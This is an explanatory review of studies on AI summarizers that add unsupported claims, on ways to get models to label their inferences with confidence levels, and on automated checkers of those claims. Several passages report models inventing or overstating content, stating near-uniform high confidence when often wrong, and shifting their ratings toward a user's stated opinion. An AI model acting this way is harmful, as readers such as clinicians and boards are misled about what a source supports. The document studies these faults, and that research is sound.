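Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a larger study, an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated a summarizer built into Epic's electronic health records at a group of seven hospitals. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content, and an automatic detector flagged 11.79% of the units as hallucinated. On five other summaries, containing 295 units, the detector agreed with doctors about 97% of the time. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and the main sample had the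 same error rate, the true hallucination rate would be nearer 9%.

### Search and news

Google's AI Overviews, the short answers above its search results, summarize several web pages at once. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 claims with the cited pages.

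| Verdict | Share of claims | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| The pages state the claim clearly | 84.6% | Consistent |
| The pages support it only loosely or by inference | 4.4% | Consistent |
| The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% | Inconsistent |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Inconsistent |
| No page addresses the claim | 7.0% | Inconsistent |

In Google's overviews, 11.0% of claims were inconsistent with the cited pages. Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts, but the 11.0% is still probably too high. The researchers could not collect text from social media sites and YouTube, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were another problem because a page could change after Google wrote the overview and before the researchers saved the page.

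A second study, by the AI company Oumi, found a much higher rate of unsupported claims. Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The cited sources supported only 67% of 4,876 claims, and most of the unsupported claims appeared in overviews that answered the question correctly. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, accuracy improved, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

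Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes, as TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports. The objection is reasonable for the accuracy figures, since a wrong answer key would mark correct answers as errors. It applies less to the support figures, which come from comparing claims with web pages. The choice of questions probably matters more. Xu and colleagues used searches that were popular at the time, many about sport and entertainment, whereas Oumi used a fixed set of test questions.

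For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as citing an article that did not support the claim, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated facts. The 45% includes faults unrelated to inference, so it is not a rate of unsupported claims.

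### Overstated findings

A summary can also say more than its source without adding a new topic, as the June claim about the second clinic does. When summaries of scientific studies do this, they usually state a conclusion about more people or situations than the study covered.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping the limits on whom a finding applied to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, such changes could turn "Missed appointments fell after the clinic moved booking online" into "Online booking reduces missed appointments" or "Clinics should move booking online".

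DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were almost five times as high for models as for human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Models told to avoid inaccuracies overgeneralized about twice as often as models simply asked for a summary.

Some of these changes may be harmless. If a trial showed that a drug worked, many doctors would accept "the drug works" as a fair conclusion, at least for similar patients. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether a summary was broader than its source, and a broader claim can still be true. The danger is that readers can't see which limits the summary removed.

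Other evaluations can miss overstatement. In one overview that Xu and colleagues collected, the 2026 Oscars were "scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m." The cited pages gave the start time, the ceremony's usual length and the previous year's scheduled end time. The overview presented a sensible estimate as a schedule, but under the study's rules the claim counted as consistent because the pages supported it by inference. Robert Williams scored statistical claims and one-sided reporting separately from unsupported claims and found far fewer problems with the first two, which averaged 2.73 and 2.71 out of 3.

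A model that has to label only its inferences may also fail to label a conclusion that is broader than the source's, because the sentence looks so much like one in the source.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Study | Rate | Unit | Judge | Separates inferences from inventions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | 3.3% to more than 10% | Summary | Vectara's checker | No |
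| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentence | Clinicians | Not in this rate |
| Williams and colleagues | 42% (GPT-4) | Summary | Two doctors | No, but lists types of error |
| Robert Williams | 1.55 out of 3 | Summary | One annotator | No |
| Epic tool, from Yesil Science | 11.79% | Small unit of content | Automatic detector | Not in this rate |
| Xu and colleagues | 11.0% | Claim | Language model | Partly |
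| Oumi | 33% | Claim | Oumi | Not in this rate |
| European Broadcasting Union | 45% | Answer | Journalists | No |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | 26% to 73% (three models) | Summary | Comparison with the original | Counts only overgeneralization |

The error rate depends most obviously on the unit counted. Under the strict rule, the note supports two of the six claims in the clinic summary, so the error rate is 67% per claim. The rate per summary is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the note supported five of the six claims. Dividing the text into smaller units usually lowers the rate, because each wrong detail then makes less of the text count as an error.

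The instructions and sources also differ. The prompts used by Vectara and in both Williams studies prohibited additions, so any inference broke the rules. AI Overviews cite a median of eight pages, any of which can support a claim, while the clinic summary's source is only four sentences long. The judges may also disagree. Robert Williams also scored his summaries with a program that tests for entailment, and its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement).

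The last column of the table matters most for studying inferred claims, but few of the studies clearly separate inferences from other claims. Xu and colleagues group supported inferences with claims that the pages support only in vaguer terms, and their category for claims that no page addresses combines reasonable guesses with inventions. Vectara's leaderboard doesn't separate inferences, although Vectara's DeepSeek experiment did. The smaller annotation studies (Ding and colleagues, Ferracane and colleagues, and FaithBench) separate them most clearly.

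### From sentence rates to summary rates

Simple arithmetic can remove one of these differences. Suppose each sentence has the same chance, p, of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, so that one bad sentence makes another no more likely. The chance that a summary of n sentences contains at least one error is then:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1.5% of sentences are unsupported, the chance that all 20 sentences of a summary are supported is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. About 26% of such summaries therefore contain at least one unsupported sentence.

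The formula can also convert a per-summary error rate into a per-sentence rate. GPT-4's emergency summaries had a median length of 235 words, or about 16 sentences if a sentence averages 15 words. For 42% of 16-sentence summaries to contain an error, about 3.3% of sentences would have to be wrong. That is roughly twice the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, whereas the published figures, 42% of summaries and 1.47% of sentences, differ by a factor of almost 30.

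Real errors, however, are not independent. AI Overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and 11% of the claims were inconsistent. If errors were independent, about 22% of overviews would have no inconsistent claims, but Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% had none. Part of the gap arises because overviews vary in length, and short ones contain fewer claims that could be inconsistent. Errors also cluster. Nearly every figure in an overview of a weather forecast may be inconsistent once the page has changed, while an overview of a stable subject has no inconsistent claims. When errors cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer summaries, so the 26% is probably too high for real summaries with that error rate per sentence.

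### The error rate among inferred claims

Conversions of this kind don't give the share of inferred claims that are wrong, which is the figure that matters most for confidence labels. Most sentences in a summary restate the source correctly, so they lower the overall error rate without making the inferences more accurate.

Two of the studies allow a rough estimate of how often a source supports claims that it doesn't clearly state. In the AI Overviews, 15,087 claims lacked clear support, and the cited pages supported 28% of these loosely or by inference. The share rises to 45% if the missing social media pages supported every claim that they could have. In Ding and colleagues' study, the source alone supported 13% of all sentences without stating their content explicitly, and it did not support another 24%. It therefore supported a similar share, about 35%, of the sentences that went beyond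 its explicit content.

Both estimates include misquotations, which are not inferences, and both would rise under a permissive rule. They still suggest that an inferred claim is far more likely to be unsupported than the headline rates imply. A model that labeled every claim in a summary "high" confidence could be right about nine times in ten overall but wrong about more than half of its inferences.

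## Getting a model to label its inferences

Besides choosing what a label means, whoever writes the instruction has to decide which claims the model should label, whether the labels should be words or numbers, and when the model should add them. Most experiments on these choices have used factual questions with short answers, so their results suggest what may work in a summary but don't prove it.

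### Tags and source passages

The first step can be to ask the model to tag each claim as stated or inferred. Without the tag, a reader who sees a "high" confidence label beside "Missed appointments fell by 30%" can't tell whether the clinic's note gives the percentage or the model calculated it. With the tag, the model can also leave confidence labels off stated claims, so the few labels that matter are easier to find.

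Models can get the tag wrong, for example by tagging "the second clinic will switch in June" as stated. Requiring the model to quote the passage behind each claim helps. The reader would see "if the board agrees" in the quotation and notice that the claim omits it. The source doesn't include a statement that the clinic is short of money, so the model would have to drop that claim or quote something irrelevant, such as the sentence about the phone line.

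A quoted passage doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a standard record for AI answers and the evidence behind them. It distinguishes between whether a citation exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model relied on it. It cites research by Wallat and colleagues in which the model had not relied on up to 57% of citations, because it had attached the source to an answer it reached in another way.

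A simple way to test whether a summary relies on its source is to change the source. If someone alters the April figure in the clinic's note from 84 to 96, the summary should report a fall of 20% instead of 30%. Ozturk and Aydiner tried a similar change on five cases, and the answers followed the altered source every time. Five cases is a small sample, and both researchers are affiliated with the organization that develops the software.

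Their record format also stores the confidence a model declares separately from the confidence the recorded evidence justifies, along with the gap between the two. If the system can't measure something, it must record that and why, instead of filling in a zero or a default score. A labeling instruction can similarly allow "cannot judge" as an answer.

### Words or numbers

Numerical confidence labels are easier to test than verbal ones, because a label like "moderate" can't be checked against accuracy until someone defines it. Verbal labels are easier to read and don't suggest a precision the model may lack, but different readers take the same word to mean different things.

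Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how differently people interpret hedged answers. They had four models write hedged answers at five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty, and paid online workers to rate from 0 to 100 how confident each answer sounded. Only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings fell within one standard deviation of the average that the most careful workers gave for that level. Careless work explains part of the spread, but probably not all of it.

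The same researchers compared GPT-5-mini's hedges, converted to numbers, with numeric confidence scores it gave directly. On two of three sets of factual questions, the hedges had a smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.21 against 0.32, and 0.23 against 0.33). But the numeric scores better separated right answers from wrong ones on those sets. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher numeric score 74% and 79% of the time, compared with 60% and 67% for hedges. On the third set, the numeric scores had a slightly smaller gap, and the two methods separated answers equally well.

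*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) describes an experiment closer to inferred claims, because the model had to draw a conclusion from a short text. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. The researchers gave 450 such problems to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the story left the answer open, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5, even though any score below 5 counted as uncertain.

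The comparison is somewhat biased against the numeric version, in which the model gave a score without first giving an answer. A 5 could therefore mean high confidence that the story didn't settle the question. The experiment also used only one model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Given this evidence, words with printed definitions are a reasonable choice for summaries that people will read, and numbers are reasonable for summaries that a program will sort. The writer should then keep the scale and the wording of the request the same, because *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence can shift when only one of them changes.

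### Strength of evidence or probability

The label can show how well the source supports a claim, as Hong and colleagues' labels did, or how likely the claim is to be correct. One prompt in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) is for the second kind of label and instructs the model to assess its own reasoning before it picks a probability.

Readers can check an evidence label against the source, but they need a record of many claims to check probabilities. The advantage of a probability is that the model can base it on knowledge from outside the source.

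Several professions have had to define such labels for human experts. The best-known schemes are the IPCC's for climate assessments; ICD 203 (*Analytic Standards*), the American intelligence standard that requires analysts to separate information from judgments; and GRADE, which medical guideline panels use to rate bodies of research.

| Scheme | Usual levels | What the level rates | How experts express probability |
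|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Very low to very high | The type, amount, quality and consistency of evidence, and how far it agrees | On a separate likelihood scale |
| ICD 203 | Low, moderate, high | The logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources | On a separate scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" |
| GRADE | Very low to high | How far a body of studies justifies trust in an estimated effect | In the estimate itself, such as the share of patients a drug helps |

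The US National Climate Assessment uses a scale like the IPCC's. For each key message, it describes the evidence, lists uncertainties and research gaps, and explains how the strength of the evidence and the agreement among sources led to the rating (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*).

Under all three schemes, strong evidence can accompany a low probability. A medical panel may have high certainty that a drug helps one patient in fifty, so the drug will probably not help any particular patient. Conversely, "At least one older patient would rather book by phone" is almost certainly true of the clinic, but the note's only evidence for it is one secondhand sentence about complaints. GRADE comes closest to a probability, since "high" means the panel is very confident that the true effect lies near the estimate,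 but the panel reaches that rating by judging the studies and doesn't attach a percentage.

The IPCC's criterion of agreement would matter in a summary of twenty documents, but it is of little use for a single four-sentence note. GRADE's procedure is easier to adapt. A panel initially rates evidence from randomized trials "high" and lowers the rating for specific faults, such as inconsistent results or evidence about the wrong kind of patient. A model can likewise start at "high" and lower its rating when a claim depends on something the source doesn't establish.

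### During the summary or afterwards

A model can label each claim as it writes the summary, or rate the claims afterward in reply to a second prompt. *PIE* (2025) reproduces typical prompts for both methods from earlier research. The one-step prompt asks for an answer "along with your confidence level". The two-step prompt asks only for the probability that each existing answer is correct.

The evidence leans slightly towards asking a model for labels after it has written the summary, although labeling during the summary takes less compute and avoids having to match labels to claims. In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024), a model judged whether statements were true, and its confidence scores matched its accuracy better when it gave them in a second step. The improvement was limited, since most scores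 fell between 70% and 90% with either prompt, and models from early 2024 are long out of date.

A second request also lets the writer present the summary as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested whether authorship alone affects confidence by showing models the same answers twice, once in the model's own message and once in the user's. It concluded that models are overconfident in their own answers.

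Even if a model rates its confidence after writing the summary, it should rate each claim separately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, point out that one score for a finished response can't show which step was unreliable. They also trained a model to print a marker whenever its reasoning became doubtful, and the first marker could appear anywhere in the response. Similarly, the board couldn't tell from a single "moderate" on the whole clinic summary whether to distrust the percentage or the cause.

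### An instruction for the clinic's note

The following instruction combines these choices by using words as labels, defining them by the strength of the evidence, and having the model write them in the same pass as the summary.

> Summarize the note, putting each claim on its own line with any conditions the note attaches to it. Mark each claim "stated" if it is in the note or "inferred" if you concluded it. Quote the passage that supports the claim, and leave the claim out if there is no such passage. For each inferred claim, list any assumptions it needs and label how strongly the note supports it. Use "high" if the claim must be true if the note is, "moderate" if the note gives evidence for it but it also needs an assumption that most readers would accept, and "low" if it needs an assumption that readers could reasonably doubt. If the note is too unclear to choose a label, use "cannot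 judge" and say why.

A model that followed the instruction correctly might return this:

| Claim | Type | Passage | Assumption | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84. | Stated | "Missed appointments fell from 120 in February to 84 in April." | | |
| Missed appointments fell by 30%. | Inferred | The same sentence | None | High |
| Older patients find online booking hard. | Inferred | "Staff say older patients have complained." | The complaints were about using the website. | Moderate |
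| Online booking caused the fall. | Inferred | "The clinic moved booking online in March" and the sentence on missed appointments | Nothing else that affects attendance changed. | Low |
| The second clinic will switch in June if the board agrees. | Stated | "A second clinic will change over in June if the board agrees." | | |

The table omits the money claim and restores the condition on the June claim. "High" corresponds to the strict rule for acceptable inferences, and "high" and "moderate" together correspond roughly to the permissive rule, so readers with different standards can use the same table. The assumptions column may help the board most, because one call to the staff could clarify what the older patients complained about.

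To get the labels afterwards, the writer would remove the labels from this instruction and send a second one: "Here are a note and some claims that another writer drew from it. Label each inferred claim." The same definitions would follow. To get probabilities, the writer would replace the definitions with ranges, such as 90% or more for "high", and specify whether they refer to the probability that a claim is supported or the probability that it is true. In the earlier example, these were 0.4 and 0.72 for the claim about older patients.

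Refining the prompt's wording further would probably help little. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that telling models to express uncertainty improved the match between their hedging and their actual confidence, but no single wording worked best for every model. Even with the best prompts, models often failed to hedge when they were unsure.

### How a model produces a label

*Read Your Own Mind* (May 2025) reported that researchers still had no consensus on what stated confidence represents or where it comes from. In several experiments published in 2026, researchers looked for the answer inside the model. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. Researchers can record the numbers each layer computes, called activations, and overwrite them to see how the output changes.

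In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence only on request, by looking back at the question and answer, or does so while answering and stores the result. Their main tests used Google's Gemma 3 27B and short answers to trivia questions. Each answer ended with a line break, followed by instructions for rating confidence and a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

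The researchers first shifted the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence, and the rating rose or fell to match. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25, while the same intervention at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. This suggests that the information forms at the line break and moves to the colon later. They then copied the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

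In another test, with a shorter prompt, Kumaran and colleagues blocked the colon's access to the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. The model had therefore formed much of its rating before reaching the request for one, and later retrieved it. Since none of the interventions accounted for the whole rating, they regard this as the main route but not the only one.

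They also tested whether the rating merely reflects how predictable the answer's words were. Several measures of word probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions just before the answer had no effect. If summaries work the same way, a label should come after its claim, because the relevant activations don't exist until the model has written the claim.

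A confidence rating can draw on a real assessment and still be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two patterns in the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible activations, so the researchers could compare them using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

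In the Qwen2.5-7B model, the similarity between the directions for correctness and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The correctness direction tracked actual accuracy closely (a correlation of 0.80), so the model contained useful information about its own errors, but its stated confidence followed a different direction. Because the two directions are nearly at right angles, the model has no single internal scale from which both readings could come. The readings could still rise and fall together, since activations don't vary equally in all directions.

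When Miao and Ungar asked a model only how confident it was that it could answer a question, the similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy in its activations was as high as 0.26. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the similarity was as low as −0.63, which means that the direction for high confidence pointed away from the one for high accuracy. This is an argument against having a model label its inferences while it writes a summary. It is not a direct test of labeling them afterwards, because in the first condition the model rated its chances without producing an answer.

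Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) traced confident errors to particular model components. They started with questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly but with high confidence. In each conversation they replaced the wrong answer with the right one, changed nothing else, and asked for the confidence score again. They then compared the activations in the two versions to find the components responsible for the difference in confidence.

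A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the models' preference for high scores over low ones on these questions. Removing 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Many of the same components turned up across different sets of questions. But the researchers had selected questions on which inserting the right answer lowered the model's confidence. On other questions, inserting the right answer raised confidence or made little difference, so these components account for one kind of overconfidence and may not account for the rest.

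### Does the label depend on the claim?

A confidence label should change when the claim changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this by collecting up to 30 of a model's answers to the same question and comparing the confidence it assigned to each. For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the distribution of likely ratings was often nearly the same whichever answer the model was rating. Telling Llama to consider its answer before rating it helped only a little, raising the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one on trivia questions from 56% to 60%.

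This seems to contradict Kumaran and colleagues, who found that confidence dropped to the lowest level when they erased the activations for the answer. But erasing an answer is a much bigger change than swapping it for another plausible one. A model's confidence could reflect whether there is a sensible answer without distinguishing well between sensible answers. Some of the pairs that Seo and colleagues compared may also have contained two wrong answers, which should get similar confidence.

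Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, attribute much overconfidence to suggestibility, the tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt. In an example from their slides, a model asked separately about two birth years for Kang Ji-hwan gives 90% confidence to both 1980 and 1990. In experiments, they also found that models were more suggestible on the kinds of claims that models more often get wrong, which fits their explanation that a suggestible model has little information of its own about the claim.

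Inferred claims have the same problem, since the source by definition doesn't state them. A model may rate "Online booking was the main cause of the fall" highly just because it was shown the sentence. One check is to ask the model separately about rival claims, for example that text reminders were the main cause, or that the clinic simply had fewer appointments in April. If it rates all three claims "high", the labels give no information about the cause.

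The user's opinion can also change a label. Koneru and colleagues asked 19 models to choose the confidence level that the National Climate Assessment's authors had given each of 770 claims. Mistral-7B chose correctly for 52.9% of claims when given only the claim and a neutral question, but for 4.3% when the user added that leading climate scientists preferred a different level. Supplying the evidence raised the figure to 38.1%, and supplying the authors' full explanation of their rating raised it to 58.6%. The models are small and no longer recent, but it still makes sense to keep the prompt free of any hint that the clinic's board hopes online booking worked.

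### When almost everything gets the top label

The most common failure is labeling nearly every claim "high". *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) reports an extreme case. Three open models classified 1,126 passages of mathematical, legal and everyday argument by the method each passage used, such as inference, analogy or contradiction. Every model labeled every passage three times and rated each label as 1 (guessing), 2 (plausible) or 3 (clear).

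The models gave 93.4% of their "inference" labels the top rating. The average rating was 2.93, which implies that they rated fewer than 1% of these labels as guesses. The top rating was about as common for case analysis (94.1%), more common for contradiction (97.6%) and less common for analogy (78.5%).

These ratings apply to the classification of a passage, not to whether an inference in a summary is correct, and the study didn't compare them with accuracy. The three models disagreed about roughly a fifth of the passages, so some of their labels must be wrong if each passage has one best answer, but the ratings on those labels might have been lower. Soares de Lima and colleagues use the high ratings to argue that the models weren't choosing "inference" merely as a default. That argument depends on the ratings being reliable, and a model that calls almost everything "clear" may also call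 its default choices "clear".

Cacioli (2026) did measure accuracy. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The model gave the highest level of confidence to 97.7% of its answers, but only 57.2% of all its answers were right. The chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one was 55%, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier reading the model's activations reached 81%, so the activations contained information about errors that the stated confidence did not convey.

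The experiment with the boxes offers a possible reason. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified patterns of activity in Qwen3-4B linked to certainty and to uncertainty. Suppressing the 20 main patterns for uncertainty cut the model's correct use of words like "might" from 99% of cases to none, but suppressing the 20 main patterns for certainty had no effect on its certain answers. The model thus appears to express certainty by default, and uncertainty only when something in the text activates a small set of patterns. Strengthening those uncertainty patterns corrected 32 of 34 errors when the model answered in words, but only 1 of 241 when it gave scores from 1 to 5.

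Asking for assumptions before the label, as the clinic instruction does, might supply that trigger. But it may not, because the models in the argument study also had to explain how each passage supported its conclusion before they rated their labels, and they still rated nearly all the labels "clear".

A large share of high ratings can be justified. Of the 770 claims from the National Climate Assessment, 76% have high or very high confidence and under 2% have low confidence. But those claims are the key messages of an expert review, and the experts had good reason to choose conclusions they could support. Nobody has filtered the inferences in a model's summary this way. If sources support only about a third of them, as rough estimates from AI Overviews and from Ding and colleagues' annotations suggest, labeling three in four "high" misleads readers.

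## Checking an inferred claim against the source

If a model labels nearly every inference "high", only a comparison with the source can show which of the labels it deserves. The comparison usually has five steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the summary.
3. Find the passages in the source that bear on the claim.
4. Decide whether those passages support it.
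5. Record the verdict, the passages and the reason.

A person or a language model can do any of these steps, and mistakes in the early ones carry through to the verdict.

### Splitting a summary into claims

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four programs that use a language model to split text into claims, including their own, Claimify. They tested the programs on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, so the results come from question answering rather than summaries. They measured how many of the extracted claims followed from the original text and how many of the text's checkable details the claims covered.

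| Program | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer it came from, so a checker could count an error against a model for something it never wrote. VeriScore rarely had this problem, but it missed 44% of the checkable details, so the check would miss any errors in those details.

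When a program splits an inferred claim into parts to check, the connection between two facts is the easiest thing to lose. For example, it might split "Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84 because booking moved online" into "Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84" and "Booking moved online". Both are in the clinic's note, so the summary would pass although nobody had checked the word "because". Splitting can also make a correct sentence wrong, for example by cutting "if the board agrees" from a sentence about the second clinic.

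Very small claims make both problems more likely. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a claim about a plastic bag ban in California also contains the claim that California exists. They cite earlier research in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking. For inferred claims, a sensible rule is to keep a conclusion with its conditions and any word that links it to a cause.

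Before splitting a sentence, Claimify checks whether it has more than one possible reading. In one example, John emphasizes the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have made the point about mentorship, or the writer may have added it. If readers probably wouldn't agree on a reading, Claimify discards the sentence. This is reasonable when checking facts in a long answer, but in a summary such a phrase may be the inference that needs checking, so it is better to keep the sentence and record that its meaning is unclear.

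### Making a claim readable on its own

A checker given only the sentence "They find it hard" can't tell who "they" are or what "it" is. Claimify would add the missing context in square brackets, as in "They [older patients] find it [online booking] hard". The brackets mark the words the program inferred, so a person can check those too.

It is hard to know how much context to add to a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson propose that missing context matters only if it would change the verdict. For example, if John Smith defends government regulation in a podcast about electric vehicles, a program might extract the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and wrongly reject the claim. By the same test, the claim that missed appointments fell by 30% should include the months it covers, because the figure may be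 wrong for any other period.

### Finding the passages

The clinic's note is short enough for a checker to read in full. A long source requires a search, which can easily miss the basis of an inference because the relevant passage may share few words with the conclusion. *ImpliRet* (2025) tested search programs on documents that answered a question only through arithmetic, dates or general knowledge. The best program scored 14.91 out of 100 on a measure of how highly it ranked the right documents. OpenAI's o4-mini scored at most 55.54% when it had thirty documents that included the right one. The documents were synthetic and the models are no longer recent, but a checker should still record whether it read the whole source or only some search results, so that readers don't mistake a failed search for an unsupported claim.

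A model can find the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small open model check 293 claims, mostly from Wikipedia and the news. Human annotators had identified the deciding evidence for 228 of them. When the researchers limited the search to a small store of such evidence, the system retrieved everything it needed for 226 claims but still reached the wrong verdict on 56 of those. The study tested fact-checking rather than summarization, but checking a summary also requires judging claims from supplied text.

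### How different checkers reach a verdict

An entailment classifier reads a source and a claim and returns a score for how well the source supports the claim. HHEM, the checker behind Vectara's leaderboard, and MiniCheck both work this way. MiniCheck's developers trained it partly on unsupported claims that they had GPT-4 write. These programs are small and take little compute, but their output includes no explanation. If one scored "Missed appointments fell by 30%" at 0.3, a user couldn't tell whether the classifier had misread the figures or failed to do the subtraction.

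A model's training data affects how well it checks claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested a general entailment model on 80 extracted claims, and its judgments differed from theirs on 32 claims in one setup and 12 in another. GPT-4o's judgments, using a prompt written for the task, differed from theirs on five.

Other checkers turn the summary into questions, answer them from the source and compare the answers with the summary. "Patients missed 84 appointments in April" becomes "How many appointments did patients miss in April?", and the note gives the same number. The 30% claim becomes "By what percentage did missed appointments fall?" The note does not contain that percentage, so a program that only looks up answers would wrongly mark the claim as unsupported.

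Ferracane and colleagues tested two question-and-answer checkers and two entailment checkers on their summaries of everyday conversations. On summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, the four checkers scored between 40% and 50%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT scored about 60% when simply asked whether each summary was consistent with the conversation.

A language model used in this way is called a judge. It can explain its verdict, but its standard depends on the prompt. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a claim only if the evidence covers all of it. If the judge combines several passages, it must name at least two and explain how they fit together. It must never fill a gap from memory. This last rule would matter for the clinic's note, because a judge might otherwise use information from its training about automatic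 booking reminders to accept the causal claim, even though the note does not mention them.

FaithJudge gives the judge model more help by showing it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. FaithBench has ten annotated summaries of each article, so the model can use nine as examples when judging the tenth.

### How accurate the checkers are

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared checkers on FaithBench and three other collections of annotated summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it catches. The table gives the results in percent, with the summaries either split into claims or left whole.

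| Checker | FaithBench, split | FaithBench, whole | Average of four collections, split | Average of four collections, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.7 | 52.6 | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck, small version | 61.6 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck, large version | 60.1 | 55.7 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.3 | 65.9 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini as judge | 67.4 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini | not tested | 84.0 | not tested | not tested |

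The FaithBench scores here leave out summaries that annotators classed as benign or questionable, because the right verdict on those is less clear. HHEM's low score on whole summaries is somewhat unfair, because HHEM was one of the checkers whose disagreements determined which articles went into FaithBench.

Splitting the summaries helped HHEM and the small MiniCheck. The two judges did slightly worse on average, though their prompts also differed. One possible reason is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and one rejected claim is enough to fail a summary, a summary with ten supported claims has about a 40% chance of failing (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But testing confidence labels requires a verdict on each claim, so the summaries still have to be split.

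The annotated examples raised o3-mini's score from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. It is also impractical for everyday use, because the clinic would have to annotate several summaries of each new note before FaithJudge could check another summary of it. That annotation makes sense for comparing models on a fixed set of articles.

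FaithJudge does worst on the additions that most resemble sound inferences, which go beyond the source but are reasonable. Annotators had classed 84 summaries with such additions as "benign", and FaithJudge passed 50 of them and flagged 34. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third verdict, it gave that verdict to only 10 of the 84. Even with human examples, it couldn't reliably recognize these additions.

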